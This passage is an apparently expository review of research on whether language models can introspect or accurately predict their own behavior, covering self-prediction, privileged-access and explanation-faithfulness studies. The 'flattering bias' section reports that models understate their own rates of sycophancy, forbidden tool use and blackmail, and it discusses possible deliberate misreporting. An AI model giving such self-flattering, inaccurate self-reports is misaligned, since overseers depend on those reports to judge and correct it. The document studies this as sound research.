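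### Facts planted about fictional chatbots

Šekrst's counts work because models repeat the standard denial almost word for word. A model can also say something about itself that no training document contains. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Context Abduction* by adding facts about three invented chatbots to the training data. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers every question with an incorrect "yes" or "no," and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels.

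The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, none of which demonstrated a chatbot's behavior. This is the reverse of training a model on demonstrations of a habit that is never named in the data. They then gave the models conversations in which the assistant had already behaved like one of the chatbots, and asked, in various wordings, "What is your name and how do you behave?"

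After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. To do this, it had to connect the German text in the conversation with a description it had read during training. The 84% figure overstates the improvement, because GPT-4o already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time when the conversation contained no replies. It failed to identify itself correctly as Albatross or Axolotl, and after replies full of vowels it was less likely to say "Axolotl" than before. GPT-4o mini did not identify any of the three.

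In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues put the evidence in the weights instead of the conversation. They trained the models in seven rounds on answers in which more and more words began with vowels, then asked the models their names without showing any examples. The GPT-4o trained on text about Axolotl learned faster. About half its words began with vowels after four rounds, while an ordinary GPT-4o took seven to reach that level.

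The rate at which the model called itself Axolotl rose over the first two rounds, then mostly fell, and from the sixth round onward was lower than before the training began. Imran and colleagues suggest that the model may have been forgetting the earlier descriptions. Whatever the cause, self-reports based on the behavior should have become more common as the behavior grew stronger.

The Pangolin result doesn't show privileged access either. Anyone who had read the descriptions and saw the German replies could give the same name.

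### What it means that a report was taught

If a self-report appears many times in the training data, and the model starts giving it just after training on those data, the model was probably taught to say it. The report is then weaker evidence that the model has access to an internal state, because the training is enough to explain it. Šekrst's case is stronger than a simple text match because it combines how often the report appears in the data with the stage at which the model's behavior changed.

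A self-report that is absent from the training data may still be an inference, a guess from general knowledge, or a reworded version of something the model read. A search for German replies followed by the name Pangolin would find no training examples, yet the model got its answer from the training data and the conversation. The models that called themselves risk-seeking had also never seen that description in their fine-tuning data. A search can also miss text that is there. Nik Khah notes that a different quotation mark or line break is enough to hide a copy from an exact search, which would miss a paraphrase too.

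A self-report can also be true if the model was taught to give it. For example, the date GPT-4o gives for the end of its knowledge matches both OpenAI's date and the measured one. The accuracy of a taught report depends on whether the people who wrote the training examples knew the answer. A developer knows when it stopped collecting data, but nobody who wrote or ranked OLMo 2's answers knew whether the model had feelings.

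A report that a model was taught to make can still be grounded. People learn words such as "pain" from others, and Šekrst accepts that this doesn't disqualify what they say. There is separate evidence that human reports depend on the states they describe, such as the way they vary with the strength of a stimulus and change in regular ways after brain damage. To show the same for a model, researchers would have to apply the usual test for grounding to a state they had identified without relying on the model's reports. Šekrst notes that anyone with the right tools could try this on OLMo 2, but that a negative result might only mean that a 1-billion-parameter model is too small to have the ability.

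## Predicting one's own answers better than another model can

A researcher can also check a model's self-reports by asking it to predict its answer to an ordinary question, and asking the question itself in a separate conversation. This is easy to do, since the researcher doesn't have to train a habit into the model or search its training data first. A correct prediction is harder to interpret, because another model might have made the same one.

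In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can. They trained two models on the same facts about one of them, then compared how well each predicted that model's behavior. By their definition, a model learns a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model does not, even when given the same question and the first model's training data. The definition does not specify how the model gets the fact. In the version they revised for a conference in 2025, they claim evidence of privileged access to some facts about behavior, and use "introspection" only in that sense.

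### "What would be the second character of your response?"

In one example, a model has to name the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji," and it answers "Togo." In a separate conversation, the model has to predict what the second character of its response would be if someone asked it the same question. The correct prediction is "o," the second letter of "Togo." For a model that would answer "Chad," the correct prediction is "h."

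The researchers asked about a property of the answer because a model could respond to "What would your answer be?" by simply answering the original question. They also asked whether the model's next number in a sequence would be even or odd, whether it would have picked B or D on a multiple-choice test, and whether it would have favored the more wealth-seeking of two business decisions. The models had to reply without written reasoning, because otherwise they could have written "Togo" and read off the second letter.

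Without training, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 32.6% of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 26.4% and GPT-3.5 16.3%. Only GPT-4o was more accurate than always guessing the most common result for each type of question, and only slightly. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 correct predictions of its own behavior, drawn from six datasets, and tested it on six others. Accuracy rose to 49.4% for GPT-4o, 48.5% for Llama and 37.3% for GPT-3.5.

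### Training another model on the same facts

The 30,000 examples contain a lot of information about how a model behaves, so the improvement could have come from them alone. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples about Llama, and did the same for other pairs of models. GPT-4o learned from the answers Llama gave after its own training, because that training had slightly changed Llama's behavior.

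| Model being predicted | Its own accuracy | Another model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 34.9% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers much less accurately than Llama did, even though GPT-4o is the more capable model. Llama also predicted GPT-4o's answers less accurately than GPT-4o did, so neither model was simply the better predictor. GPT-3.5 predicted its own answers only 0.8 percentage points more accurately than the other models predicted them.

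The trained models were also better calibrated about themselves, meaning that the probabilities they gave to possible answers were closer to the true ones. Suppose a model, when asked for an animal, says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A well-calibrated prediction of the second letter would give "a" a probability of 70%. Training had shown the models only their single most likely answer, not these percentages. On sequences of animals, Llama's average calibration error fell from 23.0 before training to 8.7 afterwards, while the other model, trained to predict Llama's answers, had an error of 21.3. The difference was smaller for other properties of Llama's answers.

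### Predictions after the behavior changes

A stored self-description could also explain the correct predictions. Binder and colleagues therefore changed the model's behavior and checked whether its predictions changed to match. They fine-tuned the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself on 1,000 ordinary answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which contained a hypothetical question or a prediction. The training also changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts.

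On prompts where the answer had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. Results on the yes-or-no questions are easier to interpret, because a prediction that doesn't match the old answer must match the new one, and guessing would match the new answer half the time. On questions about ethical stance, such as the wealth-seeking one, 76.0% of predictions matched the new answer. GPT-4 gave similar results, and GPT-3.5 gave weaker ones.

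If the model had relied on a fixed self-description, its predictions would not have changed, so the result is some evidence that its reports are based on whatever produces its answers. It is weaker evidence of privileged access, because the researchers compared the model with its earlier self and not with another model that had also seen the 1,000 new examples.

### Long answers and other failures

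The models could predict only some properties of their answers. GPT-4o predicted the third word of its output no better than a rule that always guesses the most common answer, and models had trouble predicting the main character's name in a story they would write. *Looking Inward* notes that these failures tended to involve longer answers.

They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, such as whether a hint from the user would change their answer, which is one of the predictions a safety researcher would most want. Training on self-prediction didn't clearly improve scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset, a set of tests of what models know about themselves and their circumstances, and it didn't consistently help copies of a model coordinate. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan describe the effect as small and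 limited to short tasks. It is limited to short tasks, but "small" seems harsh for a gap of 13 to 17 points.

### Whether the other model had learned enough

Binder and colleagues tested whether more training examples would let GPT-4o predict Llama's answers as well as Llama does. GPT-4o's accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2%. They also tested whether GPT-4o was confused by questions that said "your response" when the correct answer concerned a different model. Replacing "you" with "another model" when training GPT-4o to predict GPT-4 raised its accuracy only from 34.9% to 35.7%, far below the 48.6% GPT-4 achieved when predicting itself.

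They also considered whether self-prediction training had made the models' behavior simpler and so easier to predict. The advantage remained when they chose prompts on which the trained and untrained models' answers were about equally varied.

These checks make it unlikely that a shortage of examples explains the gap, at least for the pairs tested, but they don't show that GPT-4o had all the relevant evidence. Under the definition, the outsider has the first model's training data, whereas GPT-4o got only a sample of that model's answers. Binder and colleagues say they assume the two are roughly equivalent for this task. But 30,000 answers about numbers, animals and exam questions may reveal little about which country Llama would name next after Fiji. Llama doesn't have to learn that from examples, because it can process the question and produce the answer.

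### Answering silently and reading off a property

A model may predict a property of its own answer by working out the answer internally, without writing it down. Binder and colleagues call this self-simulation and suggest it as the likely mechanism. For example, suppose a model is asked what the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount" would be. Its earlier layers would compute the next word, "Fuji," and its later layers would extract the second letter, "u," all in a single pass through the network.

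Critics argue that a process like this has little to do with introspection. In the comments on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a forum post about the work, one reader suggests that fine-tuning taught the models to ignore the hypothetical. A model would then treat "What would be the third letter of your response?" as "What is the third letter of the next country in this list?" Models can already answer questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as naming the mother of the 42nd US president without writing "Bill Clinton." On this view, Llama predicts itself well because it tends to give the same answer twice.

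The researchers reply that the models did poorly before fine-tuning, so they weren't treating the hypothetical as a rewording from the start. This also fits the critic's account, which says that fine-tuning taught them to. The researchers add that the model has to take an extra step to output a single letter instead of "Honduras", but one of them agrees that the words "if you were asked" probably don't matter. The researchers think the president example differs in where the facts come from. Any capable model trained on the right text can work out who Bill Clinton's mother was, but GPT-4o couldn't work out Llama's next country even after training on thousands of Llama's answers.

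Most of the results fit silent answering. It would explain why the models fail on stories, which are too long to compose in one pass, and why predictions change when the answers do. It can also explain the calibration, because a model computes a probability for every possible next word before it produces one. "Cat" and "bat" could therefore both contribute to the probability of "a" without the model answering many times. Binder and colleagues also think the calibration suggests that the model simulates a range of possible answers, not just the most likely one.

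Accuracy below 50% is harder to explain. Another commenter argues that a model with real access to its own processing should quickly discover the strategy of working out its answer internally, and then score very high. Part of the shortfall may arise because models process text in fragments of words, which makes questions about single letters difficult. That can't explain the low scores on the third word of an answer, but those would make sense if the model can simulate only about one word ahead.

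The critic proposes a test that a model couldn't pass by answering silently. A model that dislikes violent films should be able to use that general fact about its tastes to predict, without composing the review, that it would review a slasher film negatively. One of the researchers replies that such a fact might not be privileged, since anyone who had read enough of the model's reviews could learn it too.

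### Similar models predict one another

The comments also compare self-prediction to fitting a linear regression and a logistic regression to each half of a dataset. The two linear models may well agree with each other more than either agrees with a logistic one, but that wouldn't mean that linear regression introspects. Likewise, Llama may predict Llama well because the predictor and the target are alike, in which case predicting oneself would be only the extreme case of predicting a similar model.

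*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested whether models have special access to themselves. The study used 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, and did no fine-tuning. Some of the OLMo models differed only in their random starting weights. If a model has special access to itself, it should predict itself better than it predicts one of these near twins.

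The facts in question were the models' own probabilities. Given a pair such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks," a model's direct preference is

direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence. A positive number means that the model is more likely to produce sentence 1. Its stated preference comes from asking, for example, which of the two is the better English sentence, and comparing the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2." For questions that showed both sentences, the researchers averaged over the two possible orders, because models can favor whichever option comes first.

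They then correlated each model's stated preferences with every model's direct preferences, including its own. In simplified form, they asked which of these terms explained the correlations:

match(A, B) = a + b × similarity(A, B) + c × same(A, B).

Here match(A, B) is the correlation between what model A states and the probabilities inside model B, and similarity(A, B) is how closely the two models' direct preferences agree. same(A, B) is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. Privileged access would make c positive, because a model's statements would then match its own probabilities better than similarity alone could explain. If only b is positive, the stated preferences carry information about language that similar models share.

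The grammar test began with 1,048 sentence pairs from linguistics datasets. Song and colleagues compared the models on only the 294 pairs where at least 5% of the models disagreed, because pairs that every model judges alike can't show whether a model has special access to its own judgments. The models' stated preferences and their probabilities both favored the correct answer most of the time, so the models could do the task. But a model's stated preferences never correlated with its own probabilities above .25.

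Similar models matched one another better, but there was no additional advantage for self. A model's statements matched its own probabilities significantly better than those of unrelated models, by .03, but not significantly better than those of its near twins, of versions with and without chat training, or of other models in its family. After adjusting for similarity, matches with unrelated models and with the rest of the family were each about .05 higher than self-matches, the opposite of what privileged access predicts.

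The researchers repeated the study with a simpler task, asking models which of two words better continues a text. They used four datasets of 1,000 items each: Wikipedia passages, recent news passages, nonsensical sentences, and sequences of random words. Random words have no right continuation that would make models agree, so a model with access to its own preferences should predict them better than another model can. Models showed no such advantage on any of the four datasets, even when the analysis included only the largest models.

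These results don't refute Binder and colleagues' main finding, which concerns models trained to predict themselves. Song and colleagues accept that fine-tuning, or larger private models, might give a different result. The two teams largely agree about models without this training. In the forum thread, Binder's team reports that before fine-tuning, GPT-4 predicted its own answers only a little better than other models predicted them, and Llama predicted GPT-3.5's answers better than GPT-3.5 did.

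The null result also has limits. All the correlations are at or below .25, so a modest advantage for a model's own probabilities would be hard to detect. And if two nearly identical models assign almost the same probabilities, each model's statements will match both sets about equally well.

Still, Song and colleagues are right that *Looking Inward* doesn't control for how similar its models are. Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and learned from different data. GPT-4 and GPT-4o share a developer, and GPT-4 still had an advantage of nearly 14 points, but sharing a developer doesn't make two models nearly identical. Neither team fine-tuned a nearly identical model on the same 30,000 answers. If models make these predictions by answering silently, such a model should do almost as well as the model itself, because its silent answer would usually be the same.

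### Guessing the temperature

Comsa and Shanahan's example of introspection concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The network computes a score zᵢ for every possible next word, and the software that runs it turns the scores into probabilities:

P(word i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T).

At a low temperature T, nearly all the probability goes to the word with the highest score, and unlikely words come up more often as T rises. A user can change T for each conversation, so the model can't have learned the current value of T from training data.

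Comsa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW." At a high setting, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH." Comsa and Shanahan count this as introspection under their lightweight definition, because the temperature influenced the sentence, which in turn influenced the report. But they reject Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem, in which it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. That account most likely came from imitating human writers. They offer the temperature reports as an illustration and did not measure how often such reports are right.

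In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song and colleagues tested whether language models can report their own temperature. They asked two GPT models and two Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from World of Warcraft). The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one, or didn't specify the kind. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of the four also said "HIGH" more often for the imaginary animals than for elephants.

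All four models then read the sentences and guessed the temperature at which each was written. The test used only clearly low or high temperatures. The models did no better than chance at judging their own temperature or another model's, and the model that wrote a sentence had no advantage over a different model reading it.

This objection is strong against the elephant example but weaker against self-prediction. The software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the setting affects the network only through the words already chosen, which any reader can see. In self-prediction, however, the model's own network computes which country it is likely to name next.

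### Whether a silent answer is self-access

One of Binder's co-researchers argues in the forum thread that silent simulation is a minimal kind of introspection. A person can learn something about their own values by imagining themselves at the lever in the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley would kill one person to save several, and noticing what they choose. Similarly, a model that works out how it would answer a question about subscription fees, and recognizes that the answer favors wealth, has reached a true conclusion about itself. The answer has to be particular to the model, so a model learns nothing about itself by working out that it would name Paris as the capital of France.

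Song and colleagues answer this kind of argument by saying that even if a model privately generated some text and judged its temperature from that, an outsider could do the same by prompting the model. This also applies to predicting the second letter of the next country. Anyone with access to the model can ask for the country and read the letter, with about the same computation and near-perfect accuracy, while the model's own predictions are right less than half the time. Song and colleagues' definition of privileged access compares the model with any outsider who uses no more computation, so the trained models would lack it. Yet they cite *Looking Inward* as evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models. The two positions are consistent only if the outsider can study the model's past answers but can't run it, as in Binder and colleagues' experiments.

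Self-prediction would be valuable when an outsider can't run the model in a situation, perhaps because the situation is dangerous or hard to recreate. But such situations usually involve long chains of actions, and the models fail to predict even a short story of their own.

Lindsey takes a middle position. He interprets both teams' results as showing that models model themselves better than they model others, because they have access to their own learned concepts. But he doesn't think the results show explicit awareness of their own processing, since a model could silently answer the question without such awareness. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an essay on the forum, similarly warns against reading too much into a model's success under a working definition of introspection.

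Later comparisons have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that self-trained models had no advantage in predicting how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that an outside analyst used a model's record better than the model did. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behavior helped predict that behavior more than other models' explanations did.

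## Self-predictions compared with outsiders' predictions

The self-prediction experiments in the previous section mostly concerned single answers. But someone deciding whether to trust a model usually wants to know about a tendency, such as how often it drops a correct answer when a user objects. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar asked models to predict such tendencies and compared the models' predictions with those of several kinds of outsider.

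### Rates, correlations and noise ceilings

One of their tests measures sycophancy with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The model answers a question, and a user then insists that a different option is correct. Each subject is a condition with 20 questions, and its sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons under this pressure.

To get a self-report, the researchers described the situation and asked the model in how many of 100 such cases it would switch to the user's answer. They then correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones across subjects. Suppose a model switches 10% of the time in law, 30% in chemistry and 50% in history, but predicts 2%, 6% and 10%. The correlation is 1 because the predictions rise in proportion to the real rates, even though they are much too low. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject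 scores 0. Llama-3.3-70B did this, predicting that it would never switch.

Even someone who knew the true rates would not score 1, because 20 questions measure a rate only roughly. If the true rate is 30%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling for each model on each test, which is the correlation that a perfect predictor could expect to reach despite this error. They simulated pairs of repeated measurements, checked how closely the two agreed, and calculated

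ceiling = √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in measured rates that reflects real differences between conditions. A correlation of 0.4 is poor if the ceiling is 1, but it is half of what anyone could achieve if the ceiling is 0.8. The researchers left out any combination of model and test with a reliability below 0.5, where noise outweighs the real differences.

The study covered nine evaluations. Six measured sycophancy, accuracy on MMLU, demographic bias, lying under pressure, the use of forbidden tools, and choosing an answer that earns more points but that the model believes is wrong. Two others used a simulated airline help desk, and one used scenarios that give a model an incentive to commit blackmail or worse. The twelve entries were six small and medium-sized models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each tested with and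 without written reasoning. For eight of the nine evaluations, the researchers used one set of conditions to choose the settings for their questions, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the remaining conditions once.

### The same question about AI agents in general

Blandfort and Pawar asked each question again about "capable AI agents in general" to test whether the models were relying on general knowledge of AI assistants. They also tried several other outside predictors. The table gives the average correlation with the measured rates.

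| Information available | Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst | 0.28 |
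| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Their average, with no question asked | 0.53 |

Models predicted their rates better when they had more information, but asking about the model itself never helped. When given the exact test questions, models predicted slightly worse when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.10 to +0.03, so any advantage of asking about the model itself is probably very small.

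The score of 0.35 for other models' answers overstates how much better outsiders are, because an average of many answers has less random error than one model's answer. A fairer test is whether each model's answers match its own behavior better than they match other models' behavior. The answers correlated with the model's own behavior at 0.27 and with other models' behavior at 0.25. On the conditions used for choosing settings, the self-advantage looked substantial for forbidden tools (0.21) and MMLU accuracy (0.17), but on the conditions held back for the final test, it fell to −0.11 and 0.03.

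These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since there would be nothing specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the measurable variation is specific to a model as

1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. With r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, for instance, about 44% of the variation is specific to the model. The estimate was only about 4% for MMLU accuracy, because models tend to find the same subjects hard. It was about 97% for breaking the airline's rules, but there the models saw only the opening of a long conversation, so they may have done badly because the rest was hard to foresee.

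The demographic bias test avoids both problems because models differ a lot on it and each item is a single question that the model can read in full. Yet models scored 0.26 whether they were asked about themselves or about AI agents in general.

With the exact questions, models' self-predictions added a little to what the other models' average already predicted. The remaining correlation after adjusting for this average was 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20). This could reflect self-knowledge, or it could arise because a model interpreted the questions differently from the other models.

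### Whether the general question removes the self

A model asked about AI agents in general might silently work out its own answer and report that. It would then be using the same information as when asked about "you," so equal scores on the two questions wouldn't show that the information was general rather than specific to the model.

Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact MMLU questions and asked them to predict the accuracy of another named model. The predictions correlated with the named model's accuracy at 0.21 and with the predicting model's own accuracy at 0.28. This suggests that reading a question makes a model start to process it, which affects its prediction whichever model it is asked about.

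So the general question is an imperfect control, but the comparison across models doesn't have this weakness. If silent answering gave models much information about themselves, their predictions would match their own behavior clearly better than other models' behavior. On the final test, the match was barely better. The researchers also rewrote the descriptions so that "you" never appeared before the last question. Changing the subject of that question then made a difference of only 0.01.

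Comparing a model with an analyst is also difficult because Claude Sonnet 4 might simply be better at finding patterns in a table of rates. The researchers therefore had each of the six smaller models read every model's record. Reading a record helped, but on average the models predicted their own remaining rates no better (0.24) than those of the other models (0.25).

### The flattering bias

Models consistently gave more favorable predictions for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, they gave themselves rates about 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they were shown the exact questions. On MMLU accuracy, where a high rate is good, they gave themselves higher rates. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, but they had predicted beforehand that self-reports would fall below the measured rates.

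The gap between prediction and behavior was largest for forbidden tools, where self-reports averaged 42 points too low. In the blackmail scenarios, models nearly always predicted a rate of 0%, even though they could read the full instructions and emails. In one of these scenarios, the model can cause a death by doing nothing, and some measured rates reached 85%.

A model's description of itself is "flattering" here if it is more favorable than the same model's answer about AI agents in general. The flattering answer can be the more accurate one. For picking wrong answers to earn points, the models' descriptions of themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their estimates for AI agents in general were 31 points too high.

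Part of the difference may come from how models interpret the question. A model asked what it would do often states a policy ("I would not") and answers 0%, whereas a model asked about AI agents in general estimates a frequency. In 27% of paired answers to the same test question, the self-prediction was exactly zero and the general prediction was not. The reverse happened in 3%.

Models might also know how often they engage in a behavior but avoid admitting it. The researchers tested this with a method that survey designers use for embarrassing questions. The model sees a list of behaviors and says only how many it would engage in. Comparing the totals for lists with and without the sensitive behavior gives an estimate of its rate, without the model having to admit to it. In four of the tests, these estimates had an average correlation of 0.00 with the measured rates. Asking the question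 in slang and adding that models do this all the time produced some accurate information about forbidden tools, but only from one model. Denial therefore doesn't seem to be hiding much self-knowledge, though Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

### Larger models and training on a model's own record

Larger models did not clearly give more accurate self-reports. On the four tests that allowed this comparison, their self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with an interval (−0.12 to +0.17) too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Across the twelve entries, more capable models tended to give better self-reports (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few entries this could be chance. With the exact questions, larger models scored 0.36 and smaller ones 0.32. The larger models did about as well when asked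 about AI agents in general, and their predictions fit the smaller models' behavior about as well as they fit the larger models' own behavior.

Blandfort and Pawar then fine-tuned each of four models on records of its own behavior, using 151 categories of questions unrelated to the nine tests. They showed a model several questions from one category, asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer "yes," and gave its measured rate as the correct reply. To score the trained models, they used the acquiescence gap, which is how much more often a model affirms a behavior when "yes" is the affirming answer than when "no" is. This gap differs between models much more than the plain rate of agreement does.

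On categories left out of the training, the correlation between Llama-3.3-70B's predicted and actual gaps rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But the training also changed how the models answered, shifting Llama's gaps by about 27 percentage points and those of a Gemma model by about 5. A model trained this way has learned facts about its earlier behavior that may no longer be true. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions, for example, fit its old behavior (0.95) better than its new behavior (0.85).

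Llama's behavior changed most, and its predictions correlated more strongly with its new behavior (0.93) than with its old behavior (0.74). These published figures seem to contradict the researchers' description of Llama as another model whose predictions partly describe its former behavior. Perhaps the training moved Llama's behavior toward the predictions it had learned to make about itself.

This self-knowledge mostly did not carry over to the nine tests. Llama's self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.22, but the other models' average, which uses no information from Llama, also became a better predictor of Llama's behavior, by 0.13. The training had made Llama more typical, which accounts for more than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge.

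### Explanations that help someone predict the model

A model can also explain a particular answer, for instance by saying that it predicted heart disease because of the patient's age. The true reasons for an answer are hard to observe, so researchers often test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the question changes. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

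1. A predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, and guesses the model's answer to the changed one.
2. The predictor guesses again after also seeing the explanation.
3. The researcher gives the model the changed question and compares both guesses with its answer.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior*, used both people and language models as predictors. They note that a misleading explanation can lower accuracy at the second step.

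*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, applies the procedure to 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions ask for a yes-or-no judgment about a short profile, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon quit. In these, the changed question is a real profile from the same dataset that differs in at most two details. Other questions are moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups. Five language models act as predictors, and the score is

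gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in predictors' accuracy that the explanations achieve. For example, explanations by Qwen3-32B raised accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, about 10 of the 29 points available, which is a gain of 36%. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%.

No explanation could have brought the Qwen model's score to 100%, because the model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues sampled its answers repeatedly and found that always guessing its most common answer to each question would score about 78%. This limit plays the same role as the noise ceiling.

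Some explanations misled the predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the groups, it swerved into the men. For about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong, though in some of these cases they might have been wrong without the explanation.

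### Swapping in another model's explanation

A gain in prediction accuracy doesn't show that the explanation contains anything specific to the model. Without an explanation, the predictors predicted too many changed answers. In cases where the answer stayed the same, one predictor, gpt-oss-20b, predicted a new answer 35% of the time without an explanation and 18% of the time with one. Any sensible explanation might correct this bias.

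Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the original question. They used the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with other families' explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
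| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, and chance is unlikely to explain this because none of the 95% confidence intervals includes zero. But the differences are small, since other families' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Without explanations, predictors are wrong about 29% of the time, so the GPT-5 family's lead of 4.3 points amounts to roughly 1.2 more correct predictions in every 100, and the Gemma family's lead amounts to about 0.5 more.

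In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predict that an employee will soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasizes the person's short time at the company, while Claude's cites a mixture of low pay, junior position, age and education. When the profile is changed to give the employee more education and a longer time at the company, the two models' predictions differ. All five predictors correctly predicted a model's answer to the changed profile when they had that model's own explanation, but were wrong when they had the other model's.

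Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence of privileged access, but it could have a simpler cause, as with the reports of Jean Valjean's taste in cereal. GPT-5.2 may believe that new employees are more likely to quit, and that belief could shape both its answers and its explanation. The explanation would then reveal something specific to GPT-5.2 even though the model hadn't observed how it reached its answer.

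The outsiders in this test also had little chance to do well, because each came from a different developer and was explaining its own answer to the same question, not the other model's. The comparison shows that a model's explanation is more informative about that model than an explanation from an unrelated model that gave the same answer, but not how well an outsider would do after studying the model's earlier answers.

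Reasoning in writing could also give a model an advantage, because it can read that reasoning when it explains its answer. This can't be the whole cause, since the Gemma models don't produce written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also kept leads of 3.4 and 8.9 points with reasoning switched off, although the second figure is imprecise (4.5 to 13.2). However, the researchers had the models give the explanation before the answer in some cases. The model could then read its explanation while answering, so the explanation may have helped to produce the answer.

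### Training an outsider on the same evidence

*Would this change your answer?*, by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, gives the outsider much more evidence. An automated investigator looks for surprising behavior in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to find out what causes it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function, randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min." It misstated the range of numbers the function could produce in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b," the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

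Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out the cases in between. They then show the model its own earlier conversation and ask whether the claim is true. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigator had considered each edit promising enough to test.

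One study tested for privileged access by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen's behavior, and fresh copies of both on the same number of claims about Llama's. This follows the design that Binder and colleagues used for single answers. On about 1,500 new claims about Qwen and 1,400 about Llama, each model did no better on claims about itself than the other model trained on the same data.

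All four trained models approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the conversation and the claim but had no training on these examples. The conversation therefore contains most of the information any of these models could use. Opus's predictions didn't improve when it could question tools that read the target model's activations.

Fine-tuning a model to predict its own behavior can also change that behavior, so training on its old behavior could have hidden an advantage in self-prediction. Karvonen and colleagues trained another version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty for departing from its original behavior. The penalty kept its ordinary replies almost unchanged, but the model's self-predictions did not improve. The problem Blandfort and Pawar describe is real, but it probably doesn't explain why the Qwen model showed no advantage.

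Belinda Li and colleagues did find an advantage for self-prediction with the same pair of models when they asked only whether removing a hint would change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that such advantages may be fragile, or that a model needs more training on varied tasks because it first has to learn the general patterns that an outsider can also learn.

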